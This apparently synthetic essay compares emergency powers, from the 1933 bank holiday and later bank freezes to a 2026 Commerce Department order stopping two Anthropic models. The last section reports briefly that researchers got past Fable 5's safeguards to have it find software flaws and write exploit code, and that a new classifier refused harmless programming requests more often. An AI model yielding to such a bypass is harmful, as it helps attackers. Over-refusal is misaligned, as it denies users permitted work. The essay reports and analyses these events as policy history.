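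Roosevelt's use of the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act was doubtful for two reasons. The country was at peace, and the 1917 text exempted credit for transactions carried out wholly within the United States, whereas a bank holiday mainly stops Americans from withdrawing dollars from American banks. But a 1918 amendment had allowed the president to prohibit the "hoarding" of gold and currency, and Roosevelt's proclamation gave hoarding as a reason for the closure.

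Hoover's attorney general, William Mitchell, saw only a "shoe string" on which to base such an order. He had advised Hoover to issue it only if the incoming administration agreed and congressional leaders promised to ratify it promptly. Roosevelt issued his proclamation without a formal promise of that kind, and it cited the law only as the "Act of October 6, 1917", which hid the law's awkward title.

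### Congress approves past and future orders

The Emergency Banking Act, printed in *Public Laws of the Seventy-Third Congress of the United States of America* (U.S. Congress, 1933), removed the doubt three days later. Section 1 approved everything the President and the Treasury Secretary had done under section 5(b) since 4 March or would do under it in future. Section 2 extended section 5(b) from wartime to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President", and left out the 1917 exemption for domestic credit.

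Congress ratified the bank holiday knowing its terms, but it could not know what later orders would contain. It also let the President decide what counted as an emergency and when an emergency was over.

Section 4 of the same Act shows that a narrower law was possible. In any emergency the President proclaimed, it limited Federal Reserve member banks to the business the Treasury Secretary allowed. This would have covered many of the banks in a future run without giving anyone power over other parts of the economy. But it left out thousands of state banks, and it had no end date either.

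Members of Congress had little time to compare these options. The House debated the bill for 38 minutes while the Speaker read aloud from a draft, because members had no copies. The haste was reasonable, since the banks were shut and the first proclamation was about to expire. But adding a sentence to end the new power after a year would not have delayed the reopening, and Congress could have renewed it if it was still needed.

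### From gold to foreign investment

On 5 April 1933 Roosevelt used section 5(b) to order people to hand in most of their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates. Another order, on 28 August, barred private ownership of gold coins and bullion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996). These orders at least had a purpose close to that of the bank holiday, which gold withdrawals had helped to cause. But the ban remained in force for four decades after the crisis, until Congress overturned it with laws passed in 1973 and 1974.

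Later uses had less to do with banking. In 1941 Roosevelt used the authority to control consumer credit. That December, after the United States entered the Second World War, Congress added a power to seize foreign-owned property permanently.

Section 5(b) required a declared emergency, but the emergency didn't have to be recent or related to the new order. Presidents could therefore rely on old declarations, as shown in the table, which follows Casey and colleagues.

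| Date | President | Measure | Emergency used |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1950 | Truman | Sanctions on North Korea and China | Korean War, 1950 |
| November 1960 | Eisenhower | Changes to the gold rules | Banking crisis, 1933 |
| July 1962 | Kennedy | Changes to the gold rules | Banking crisis, 1933 |
| January 1968 | Johnson | Limits on American companies' investment abroad | Korean War, 1950 |
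| August 1971 | Nixon | A 10 percent surcharge on imports | A new one, over trade and the dollar |
| September 1976 | Ford | Export controls, after the law behind them lapsed | Nixon's, 1971 |

Lyndon Johnson's order of 1 January 1968 is the clearest case of the authority being reused for another purpose. Britain had just devalued the pound, and Johnson wanted to keep more dollars from leaving the United States. He relied on the emergency that Truman had declared over Korea 17 years earlier. Section 5(b) allowed this, so the order was probably lawful, but it was still an abuse in the sense used here. House and Senate committees concluded in 1977 that presidents had abused the power by using it in circumstances far removed from the original emergencies.

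When the Export Administration Act lapsed because Congress had not renewed it in time, Ford kept its controls in force under section 5(b). An emergency power can therefore cancel the effect of an expiry date in another law.

Law professor Harold Maier told a House committee that Congress was partly responsible because it had repeatedly approved broad readings of section 5(b) after the fact, either openly or by silence. The SEC made a similar argument for its repeated suspensions and lost, but the securities statute had a ten-day limit that a court could enforce, while section 5(b) had none.

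### Four emergencies and 470 statutes

In January 1973 a Senate special committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias began to study how to end the emergency Truman had declared in 1950, the only one its members knew to be in force. They found three others still in force: Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and two that Richard Nixon had declared, one over a postal strike in March 1970 and the other over trade and the dollar in August 1971.

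That November, the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency also published *Emergency powers statutes* (1973), which listed 470 special laws that a president could use in an emergency. Nobody had a recent, complete list, so the committee's staff had to search the Air Force's computerised copy of federal law in Colorado for terms such as "national emergency" and "invasion", and then check thousands of results by hand.

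A single declaration could activate many of these laws at once, whatever had caused the emergency. A president who declared an emergency over a postal strike, for example, could send military personnel to assist any foreign country, and the Federal Communications Commission could change broadcasters' licences. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) noted that most living Americans had spent their whole lives under emergency rule.

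That is true as a matter of law, but it exaggerates the effect on daily life, because presidents left many of the powers unused. The Defense Department told the committee that it had used the law on foreign assistance only to send non-combatant advisers to Latin America, Liberia and Iran. The danger was that a later president could read the same words more broadly without having to tell Congress.

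### What the Acts of 1976 and 1977 changed

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers based on the four old emergencies, but only after two years, so that departments could ask for permanent laws to replace them. For new emergencies, the President has to publish a declaration, send it to Congress and name the laws he intends to use. He must also report on what he does and what it costs. Declaring an emergency over a postal strike would therefore no longer give him unrelated powers unless he named them publicly.

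Congress weakened the expiry rule in the National Emergencies Act before passing the Act. The special committee's first bill, in August 1974, would have ended emergencies automatically. That October, a compromise with the administration replaced automatic expiry with a review by Congress every six months. In September 1975 the House added the milder expiry rule that became law, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it. The Act sets no limit on the number of renewals.

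It also left section 5(b) alone at first, because the State Department needed that section for sanctions against Cuba, North Korea and other communist countries. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which became law on 28 December 1977, confined section 5(b) to wartime again and let the existing sanctions continue if the President renewed them each year.

The 1977 Act gave presidents separate powers for peacetime emergencies. They can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but they cannot regulate purely domestic dealings as Roosevelt did. They must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. They must also consult Congress beforehand where possible and report to it every six months. The House committee that wrote the Act expected emergencies to be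 "rare and brief".

The Treasury did not formally cancel the two bank holiday proclamations until December 1982, when it described them and related orders as "obsolete for many years". Congress never repealed the clause approving Roosevelt's past and future orders, and the U.S. Code (2011) still printed it. As the Congressional Research Service explained in 1996, the clause approves only orders made under section 5(b), which a president can no longer use in peacetime. Some members of the militia movement were therefore wrong to take it as proof that Americans still lived under emergency rule.

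### Why renewal became routine

By 15 January 2024, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under the 1977 Act, and 39 were still in force. Emergencies declared in the 1980s lasted four years on average, compared with 11 years for those declared in the 1990s and 15 years for those declared in the 2000s. The first, which Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 after Iranians took American embassy staff hostage, was still in force. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency now provides a legal basis for resolving disputes over who owns the former Shah's assets.

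The number of declared emergencies rose partly because of the 1977 Act itself. Presidents declared only four in the four decades before the Act because they could use each one for many purposes. The Act requires a new declaration for each independent use, so the longer list partly reflects better record-keeping. That requirement doesn't explain why the emergencies last so long.

Renewing an emergency is easy because the President only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress before the anniversary, and nobody else has to agree. Letting one lapse can have immediate drawbacks, such as releasing frozen property that the government wants to use in negotiations. A president who renews an unnecessary emergency faces few consequences, so renewing is the safer choice.

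An emergency that protected payments to Russia for uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons ended on 21 June 2012 because no renewal notice had appeared in time. Barack Obama declared a new emergency four days later and restored the protection. The gap was short because the law allowed the President to declare a new emergency on the same facts. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that the SEC could not restart trading suspensions in this way.

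### How Congress lost its veto

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house and does not go to the President. In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court held that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional because Congress cannot cancel an executive action without giving the President a chance to sign or veto the measure.

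In 1985 Congress therefore changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. If every member votes, a concurrent resolution needs 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators, while overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. A president who declared an emergency is unlikely to sign a resolution ending it, so in practice just over a third of either house can keep it in force.

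Between 2019 and January 2024, members of Congress introduced 15 joint resolutions to end emergencies, five of them involving the 1977 Act. No emergency under the 1976 Act had ended without the President's consent. But Congress made little effort to end emergencies before 2019, so the ruling cannot be the only reason they last so long.

### The tariff ruling of 2026

Donald Trump was the first president to use the 1977 Act for tariffs. In February 2025 he announced tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, mainly over illegal drugs. That April he declared the trade deficit an emergency and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every trading partner. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the government argued that this includes imposing tariffs.

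The Supreme Court rejected this six to three on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that regulating does not usually include taxing. None of the other verbs in the clause, such as "block" and "prohibit", allows the President to raise money, and Congress has mentioned tariffs expressly when it meant to delegate the power to impose them. This account follows the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

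The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 came up again because the 1977 Act had copied the words "regulate" and "importation" from the version of section 5(b) that Nixon used for his surcharge. His proclamation had avoided naming the 1917 law because its title would have been embarrassing in a measure aimed mainly at allies, but his lawyers relied on it in court. In 1975 an appeals court agreed that the words allowed some tariffs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with two others, argued that Congress knew of that decision when it reused the words two years later. The majority replied that one narrow decision by a lower court had not settled what the words meant. Kavanaugh's point about the history is reasonable, but accepting his argument would have turned one disputed use of the 1917 law into a permanent power under the 1977 Act, which was meant to restrain the older law.

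Roberts and two other justices also relied on the "major questions doctrine", which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for a step of great economic or political importance. That reasoning could have made it harder for the executive to find new powers in other old emergency laws. But the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary, so that part of Roberts's opinion does not bind lower courts.

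The ruling ended one use of the Act but left the President's power to declare emergencies and impose sanctions unchanged. It came more than a year after the first tariffs, which had stayed in force because the lower courts put their own rulings against them on hold. Later on the day of the ruling, Trump announced a 10 percent surcharge under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used before, according to *Section 122 Tariffs* (2026). Section 122 allows a surcharge for only 150 days unless Congress extends it by law. The President could therefore replace some of the tariffs at once, but only under a time limit that he could not extend alone.

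### The case for standing authority

The events of March 1933 are a good argument for passing emergency laws in advance, since a clear statute would have removed one of Hoover's reasons for waiting.

With standing authority, people can also read in advance what the government may do in an emergency. Under the older practice, presidents sometimes acted without legal power and then asked Congress to approve what they had done. Justice Robert Jackson made this point in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills, and he wrote that emergency statutes are law even while dormant. But he also raised the possibility that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and he thought them compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them.

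Defenders of the 1977 Act can add that Congress often wants presidents to use it. In 1986 Congress told Ronald Reagan to use the Act's powers to help Haiti recover assets from its former dictator, and waived the requirement to declare an emergency. Many later sanctions laws work similarly. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argues that such statutes bring emergencies inside the constitutional order. On this view, long emergencies mostly show that Congress and the President agree on foreign policy. This is probably true of many sanctions, but if both branches support a policy for 15 years, Congress has had time to write it into ordinary law.

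In 2019, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed ending emergencies after six months unless Congress votes to renew them, and capping them at five years. With 39 emergencies in force, this could mean 78 votes a year in each house. Some sanctions with broad support might lapse because Congress was busy or deadlocked. Congress could reduce that risk by voting on several emergencies at once and moving the oldest programmes into permanent law, but it would have to do so before the deadlines.

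### An expiry date on the order or on the statute

Under Roosevelt's first proclamation, the bank closure was to end after four days, but this deadline put no limit on section 5(b). He could issue a second proclamation, and later presidents could use the same section for other purposes. An expiry date on an order doesn't limit how long the power behind it remains available, how often officials can use it or what they can use it for.

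Ending the statute would have limited all three. If section 5(b) had lapsed in March 1934, Johnson would have needed a new law from Congress to restrict foreign investment in 1968, but a president facing another bank run might also have had to wait for one. Limiting a law to a narrow purpose avoids that delay, but it works only if officials and courts keep to the purpose. Congress passed the Feed and Forage Act in 1861 so that cavalry in the West could buy feed for their horses while Congress was out of session, but in 1958 the government used it to pay for marines in Lebanon.

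## Closures with no fixed end: New York in 1914, Argentina, Cyprus and Greece

An expiry date is hard to keep if the problem that caused the closure persists. In 1933 officials replaced a four-day closure with an open-ended one, then reopened most banks within the month. The authorities in the first four cases below took much longer. The fifth closure, in Ohio, also lasted longer than announced, but many depositors waited only days or weeks.

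| Closure | Announced length | Actual length | What stayed restricted | What had to be true before it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange, July 1914 | None | Four and a half months | Internationally held stocks, for three more days | The pound was cheap enough that gold had stopped leaving |
| Argentina, December 2001 | 90 days | A year for cash limits | Term deposits, until at least April 2003 | The peso had steadied after losing about 70% of its value |
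| Cyprus, March 2013 | A few days for the banks; about a month for the controls | 12 days; two years | Cash withdrawals, then transfers abroad | A rescue loan, and banks with new capital |
| Greece, June 2015 | About a week for the banks | Three weeks; four years for the controls | Cash withdrawals and transfers abroad | A rescue loan, and banks with new capital |
| Ohio thrifts, March 1985 | Three days | Days for some, about three months for others | Accounts at thrifts that could not yet reopen | Federal deposit insurance, or a buyer |

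### New York, 1914

Less than 15 minutes before the opening bell on 31 July 1914, as war broke out in Europe, the governors of the New York Stock Exchange voted to suspend trading and set no date for reopening. The public explanation was a mass of sell orders that had built up overnight. But *Birth of the Federal Reserve* (Silber, 2003) reports that Treasury Secretary William McAdoo had also suggested the closure that morning, through the banker J. P. Morgan Jr.

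European selling threatened the country's gold as well as share prices. A European who sold American shares received dollars, and he could demand gold for them. Normally he would buy pounds instead, because shipping gold was expensive. But once a pound cost more than about $4.90, shipping gold was cheaper. On 31 July the pound stood at $4.98, and within a week dealers were quoting more than $6, though hardly anyone traded at that price.

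Congress dealt with the domestic side of the crisis within days by letting banks issue up to about $1 billion in emergency notes, of which they needed less than $400 million. But the notes could not be used to pay Europeans, so closing the exchange still helped keep gold in the country.

Silber argues that the threat of a crash, if it ever existed, had passed by the end of August. A smaller New York exchange opened for half an hour on 31 July, and of the six stocks that traded there, two rose, two fell and two did not move. This is weak evidence, since only a few hundred shares of each changed hands, but prices in an informal street market were also almost unchanged in late August and only about 2.5 percent lower in September.

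In his view, the exchange stayed shut because McAdoo was about to launch the Federal Reserve, whose notes had to be partly backed by gold. The regional Reserve Banks opened on 16 November, a few days after the pound fell below $4.90. Bond trading resumed on 28 November, and stocks followed on 12 and 15 December.

If Silber is right, McAdoo used the closure, which was meant to stop a panic, to protect a new central bank. That comes close to reusing the authority for another purpose. The evidence is circumstantial. McAdoo had no legal power over the exchange and never publicly gave this reason, though newspapers reported that Washington did not want the exchange to reopen. Protecting gold had also been one of the aims from the first day, so the purpose changed only in part. Because the closure had no end date, nobody had to say which purpose still justified it.

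Trading continued outside the exchange. About 35 brokers gathered behind it in New Street and handled 8,000 to 12,000 shares on an average autumn day, compared with about 250,000 for the same stocks before the closure. The exchange persuaded the leading newspapers not to print the brokers' prices, but a theatre and horse-racing paper printed them anyway. Silber (2003), in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 2.47 percent in New Street, compared with 1.34 percent on the exchange in July.

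The New Street market let investors who needed cash sell their shares, and Silber thinks this also relieved the pressure to reopen the exchange. A way around a long closure can therefore make it last longer.

### Why a government softens a freeze, and why that can start a run

Depositors shut out of their banks have no informal market like the one on New Street, so a government comes under heavy pressure to let some of them withdraw cash. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a firm promise to suspend withdrawals prevents a run, but Diamond notes that it is hard to convince people that the bank will suspend them at the right time.

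In *Bank Runs and Institutions*, Ennis and Keister (2007) asked what a well-meaning government would do if a run started anyway. To illustrate their argument with Diamond's example, suppose all 100 depositors line up in random order to withdraw $1.28 each, although only 25 need the money now.

When the 26th person asks for cash, the government knows that a run is under way. But about 19 of the 75 people still waiting need cash now, and a freeze would keep it from them. The government cannot tell who they are, so it can reach more of them only by continuing to pay everyone in order. Three-quarters of that money goes to people who could have waited, and each $1.28 paid now would have grown to $2.56 if the bank had left it invested.

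| Depositors paid before the freeze | Urgent cases left unpaid | What each patient depositor gets by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 19 | $2.42 |
| 50 | 12 or 13 | $1.92 |
| 65 | About 9 | $1.28 |
| 75 | About 6 | $0.43 |

(The model assumes that people with an urgent need have no use for the money later, so the patient depositors share what is left.)

A patient depositor who expects the freeze to come before the 65th payment does better by waiting, even if everyone else runs. If she expects it to come later, she should run too. Ennis and Keister prove that when depositors are sufficiently risk-averse, a government trying to do its best for them will freeze too late. Depositors can foresee this, so a run becomes reasonable. A threat to freeze at once would prevent the run if depositors believed it, but they don't believe the government would carry it out.

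Courts can cause the same problem. Suppose the bank kept $32 in cash and put the other $68 into projects. The government freezes deposits as soon as 25 payments have used up the cash. Judges then correctly identify the 19 or so urgent cases and award them $1.28 each, about $24 in total. If the bank can sell its projects at full cost, each patient depositor still gets $1.56 by waiting. If they sell for only 50 cents on the dollar, the bank has to sell projects that cost $48 to raise the $24, and each patient depositor gets 71 cents. In this example, patient depositors do better by running whenever projects sell for less than 75 cents on the dollar.

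The judges could instead award smaller sums, which would preserve more for other depositors. In the model, this prevents runs if depositors are not very averse to risk. If they are very averse to risk and early sales are costly enough, a run is still possible.

### Argentina, 2001 to 2006

Argentina's freeze was late and partial, and the government could not control the courts. When it began on 1 December 2001, deposits had already fallen 21.8 percent from their February peak, according to Ennis and Keister. Depositors had withdrawn more than $2 billion the previous day. VOA's *Argentina Introduces Sweeping Bank Reforms* (2001) reported that economy minister Domingo Cavallo limited cash withdrawals to $250 a week and said the measures would last 90 days.

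The decree was to remain in force until the day after the government completed an exchange of its public debt, according to the translation in Marval's *New Decree Limiting Dollar And Peso Deposit Withdrawals* (2009), a note by an Argentine law firm. The decree did not mention 90 days. The central bank could ease the limits sooner if total deposits rose above their level at the end of September and interest rates looked normal. But the freeze made deposits less likely to rise, because people are reluctant to deposit money they cannot withdraw. The SEC's short-selling ban of 2008 also ended with an outside event, but it had to end by a fixed date even if that event had not happened.

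The freeze also did not address the cause of the run. Argentine law guaranteed the exchange of one peso for one dollar, and after years of recession few people believed that the guarantee would last. The Congressional Research Service's *The Argentine Financial Crisis* reports that riots broke out, the president resigned on 20 December, and six days later his successor suspended payments on the public debt. In January 2002 another new government abandoned the one-to-one exchange rate and locked larger bank balances into term deposits for at least a year. In February it converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.4 to the dollar.

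By late May a dollar cost 3.6 pesos. A $10,000 deposit had become 14,000 pesos, worth about $3,900 before adjusting for inflation, so depositors who joined the run in November had been right to withdraw their money.

On 1 February the Supreme Court ruled five to zero that the freeze was unconstitutional and called it "irrational", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentine Court Overrules Bank Freeze* (2002). Three days later the president delayed enforcement of the ruling for six months, and Congress moved to impeach all nine justices.

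Individual depositors kept suing, and by June 2003 they had filed nearly 192,000 cases. Courts had awarded them 14 billion pesos, more than a fifth of all the deposits in the system in March 2002. Because some judges ordered banks to pay the full dollar value, the banks paid this amount to clear debts recorded at only 7.8 billion pesos. Depositors who sued could do much better than those who waited, so people kept withdrawing money through the courts. In April 2002 the government had to close the banks completely for a week.

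The cash limits, known as the *corralito* or "little pen", ended in December 2002. Depositors did not rush to withdraw their money, according to MercoPress' *Argentine peso remains stable after banking restrictions lifted* (2002). The freeze on term deposits, known as the *corralón*, continued. It originally covered about $40 billion, according to MercoPress (2002).

Marval's *Government lifts the “corralón” (freezing of deposits)* (2003) describes the government's April 2003 offer to release these deposits. Those with up to 42,000 pesos could have their money at once. Larger depositors had to wait another 90 or 120 days, and former dollar depositors also received government bonds for part of their loss. Owners of only 13 percent of the frozen deposits accepted in the first week, so the government extended the deadline by a month. The last big dispute ended in December 2006, when the Supreme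 Court upheld the conversion into pesos but ordered banks to add enough inflation adjustment and interest to restore roughly the original dollar value (MercoPress' *Argentine banks must return 2001/02 frozen deposits* (2006)).

These events closely resemble Ennis and Keister's model, but they do not prove that depositors ran because they expected a soft freeze. The model's banks are sound, whereas Argentine depositors had good reason to fear a devaluation however the government handled withdrawals. An immediate and complete freeze might have kept more money in the banks, but it would not have prevented the devaluation.

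### Cyprus and Greece

Cyprus and Greece reopened their banks within weeks, but depositors could not move their money freely for years. Cyprus kept its banks shut after the weekend of 16 March 2013 while it negotiated a rescue loan. The first plan would have taken 6.75 percent even from insured deposits, and parliament rejected it. The European Central Bank then warned that it would cut off emergency lending to Cypriot banks after 25 March unless there was an agreement.

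The second plan spared insured deposits. It wound up Laiki, the second-largest bank, and eventually turned nearly half of the uninsured deposits at Bank of Cyprus, the largest, into shares. Banks reopened on 28 March with a withdrawal limit of €300 a day and tight controls on payments abroad.

Officials expected to lift the controls in about a month but kept renewing them through short-term decrees. That summer the government published a plan that tied each step in lifting them to progress in repairing the banks and gave no dates. It removed the domestic limits first, and the last controls on transfers abroad ended in April 2015.

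Greece closed its banks on 29 June 2015, after talks with its creditors had broken down and the ECB had refused to increase its emergency lending. The closure was supposed to last until just after a 5 July referendum on the creditors' terms. But voters rejected the terms, and the banks were still just as short of cash. They reopened on 20 July, once Greece had accepted a new rescue and the ECB had raised its lending limit. Limits on cash withdrawals, initially €60 a day, remained until October 2018, and the last controls ended in September 2019.

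Cyprus may have lifted its restrictions sooner than Greece because it settled in the first two weeks who would bear the losses. Greek depositors also feared that their country would leave the euro and, as Argentina had done, convert their savings into a weaker currency. Banks can open for ordinary business while that fear remains, but the government can hardly let everyone move their money abroad.

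### Ohio, 1985

In March 1985 Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati collapsed after losing heavily in a fraud at a Florida securities dealer. Home State was a thrift, a savings bank that mainly makes home loans, and its losses were more than Ohio's deposit insurance fund could cover. Customers of other thrifts insured by the same fund began to withdraw their money. On 15 March Governor Richard Celeste closed about 70 of these thrifts, at first for three days.

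Three days was too short here as well, but the state legislature quickly passed a law that let thrifts reopen fully if they obtained federal deposit insurance or could show that they qualified for it. The strongest began to reopen within days. Home State's customers waited about three months, until another company bought the thrift in June with help from state funds. That was still shorter than the year or more that many Argentines waited.

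Ohio's problem was much easier to solve. Its depositors doubted one insurance fund, and a stronger insurer already existed. The Federal Reserve could lend dollars to the thrifts, and nobody thought Ohio would abandon the dollar.

The other governments could not supply cash so freely. More than 60 percent of Argentine deposits were in dollars, which the country's central bank could not print. Argentina was also in a slump in which output fell by about 20 percent over three years, according to the IMF. Cyprus and Greece depended on the ECB, which would not increase its support without a rescue agreement. A binding deadline would not have created the missing dollars or euros. It might have forced a quicker decision about who would bear the losses, or the banks might have reopened and run out of cash the same day.

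These cases suggest that a short deadline is credible only if officials can fix the cause of the closure in time, as the promise of support for reopened banks helped them do in 1933. They do not show that a fixed end date would have shortened the closures. A lack of cash is not the whole explanation, because New York's banks had plenty of emergency notes by August 1914 and the exchange still stayed shut until December. A deadline there would at least have made the exchange, or McAdoo, give a reason for keeping it closed.

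## Government powers to stop an AI system, set beside the financial ones

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Like the New York Stock Exchange's closure in 1914, the order had no end date. Commerce relied on export-control law, which Congress had not written for stopping AI systems. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed powers designed for that purpose. The two most detailed proposals would give companies more protection than they had in June, but neither limits how long a stop can last.

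### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against this use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

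Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg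 report reprinted by News Times.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. In his blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) recorded when this happened. His script sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later the script received an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8. The stop had taken a little over four and a half hours to reach him.

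### An export law applied to a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

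The second ground is far narrower than the order, which required Anthropic to have a licence to serve a dentist in Toronto as well as an intelligence officer in Moscow.

Both grounds also require that using a model counts as exporting it. When somebody in Toronto types a question, the model runs on a company's computers, and the user receives only the answer, not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Commerce said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

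Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can leak some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not restrict showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously work out the protected source code from it.

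No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Samuel Sloan had faced a similar problem when the SEC let its suspension of Canadian Javelin lapse. An order without an end date is easier to challenge than a ten-day one, but only while it stays in force, and the government can lift it when a lawsuit becomes inconvenient. Nothing suggests that Commerce lifted this one for that reason.

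### What each side said about the danger

On the first day, the official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

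Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce could therefore withdraw a product used around the world with less consultation than it needs for a single licence, whereas the SEC needs the President's cooperation to close the whole stock market.

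Anthropic said the government had at first given it only verbal evidence. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including rivals' models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. If those results are right, stopping Fable 5 protected very little, because an attacker could have used another model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

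Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself. The government's evaluation isn't public, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests. Officials could also reasonably have worried that a bypass found within three days of release would lead to worse ones. That was a good reason for a short stop while somebody checked, but it weakened as the test results came in.

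Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, the US House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same capability, what criteria would end the restriction, when that might happen and who would decide. The first page of an ordinary SEC suspension notice shows when the suspension will end and who decides.

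### The terms of lifting

Commerce eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for users the government had vetted. This is somewhat like 1933, when officials reopened the banks they trusted before the rest. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

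On 30 June he withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often.

According to Spencer Fane's summary, Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for current and future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane was not a neutral source, having represented Legion against the order, but it quoted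 the clause reserving this right.

On the first day, the official said the stop would last until the government had strengthened its own systems. It ended instead when Anthropic had changed its product and made promises about models it had not yet built. Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse these conditions because its newest product was switched off and it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier.

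A limit of ten business days, counted from that Friday and skipping Juneteenth, would have run out on 26 June, the day of the partial lifting. Commerce would then have had to explain why Fable 5 needed to stay off for the last four days.

### Was the June order an abuse?

The order had no time limit, so Commerce could not have exceeded one. There is a stronger case that Commerce used the power outside its stated grounds, because a rule about military intelligence in particular countries cannot easily justify a ban on every foreigner. The interim-controls power is broader, but the members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed its notice procedure. Mayer Brown, which advises companies on these rules, accepted that the model's reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

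Favouritism is possible but unproven. Before June the Trump administration had already fought with Anthropic, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Other companies' models that could apparently do the same things stayed on sale. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers at first, so Anthropic was not the only target. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic again because "They've done what we asked", a reason that would cause some alarm if a bank examiner gave it for reopening a bank.

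The most serious concern is that the government could reuse export control for another purpose. On 2 June President Donald Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government new models before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow that path. He was describing export control as a way to enforce a scheme that the President had called voluntary. This is how the official in charge expected the precedent to work, though it doesn't show that the June order had that aim.

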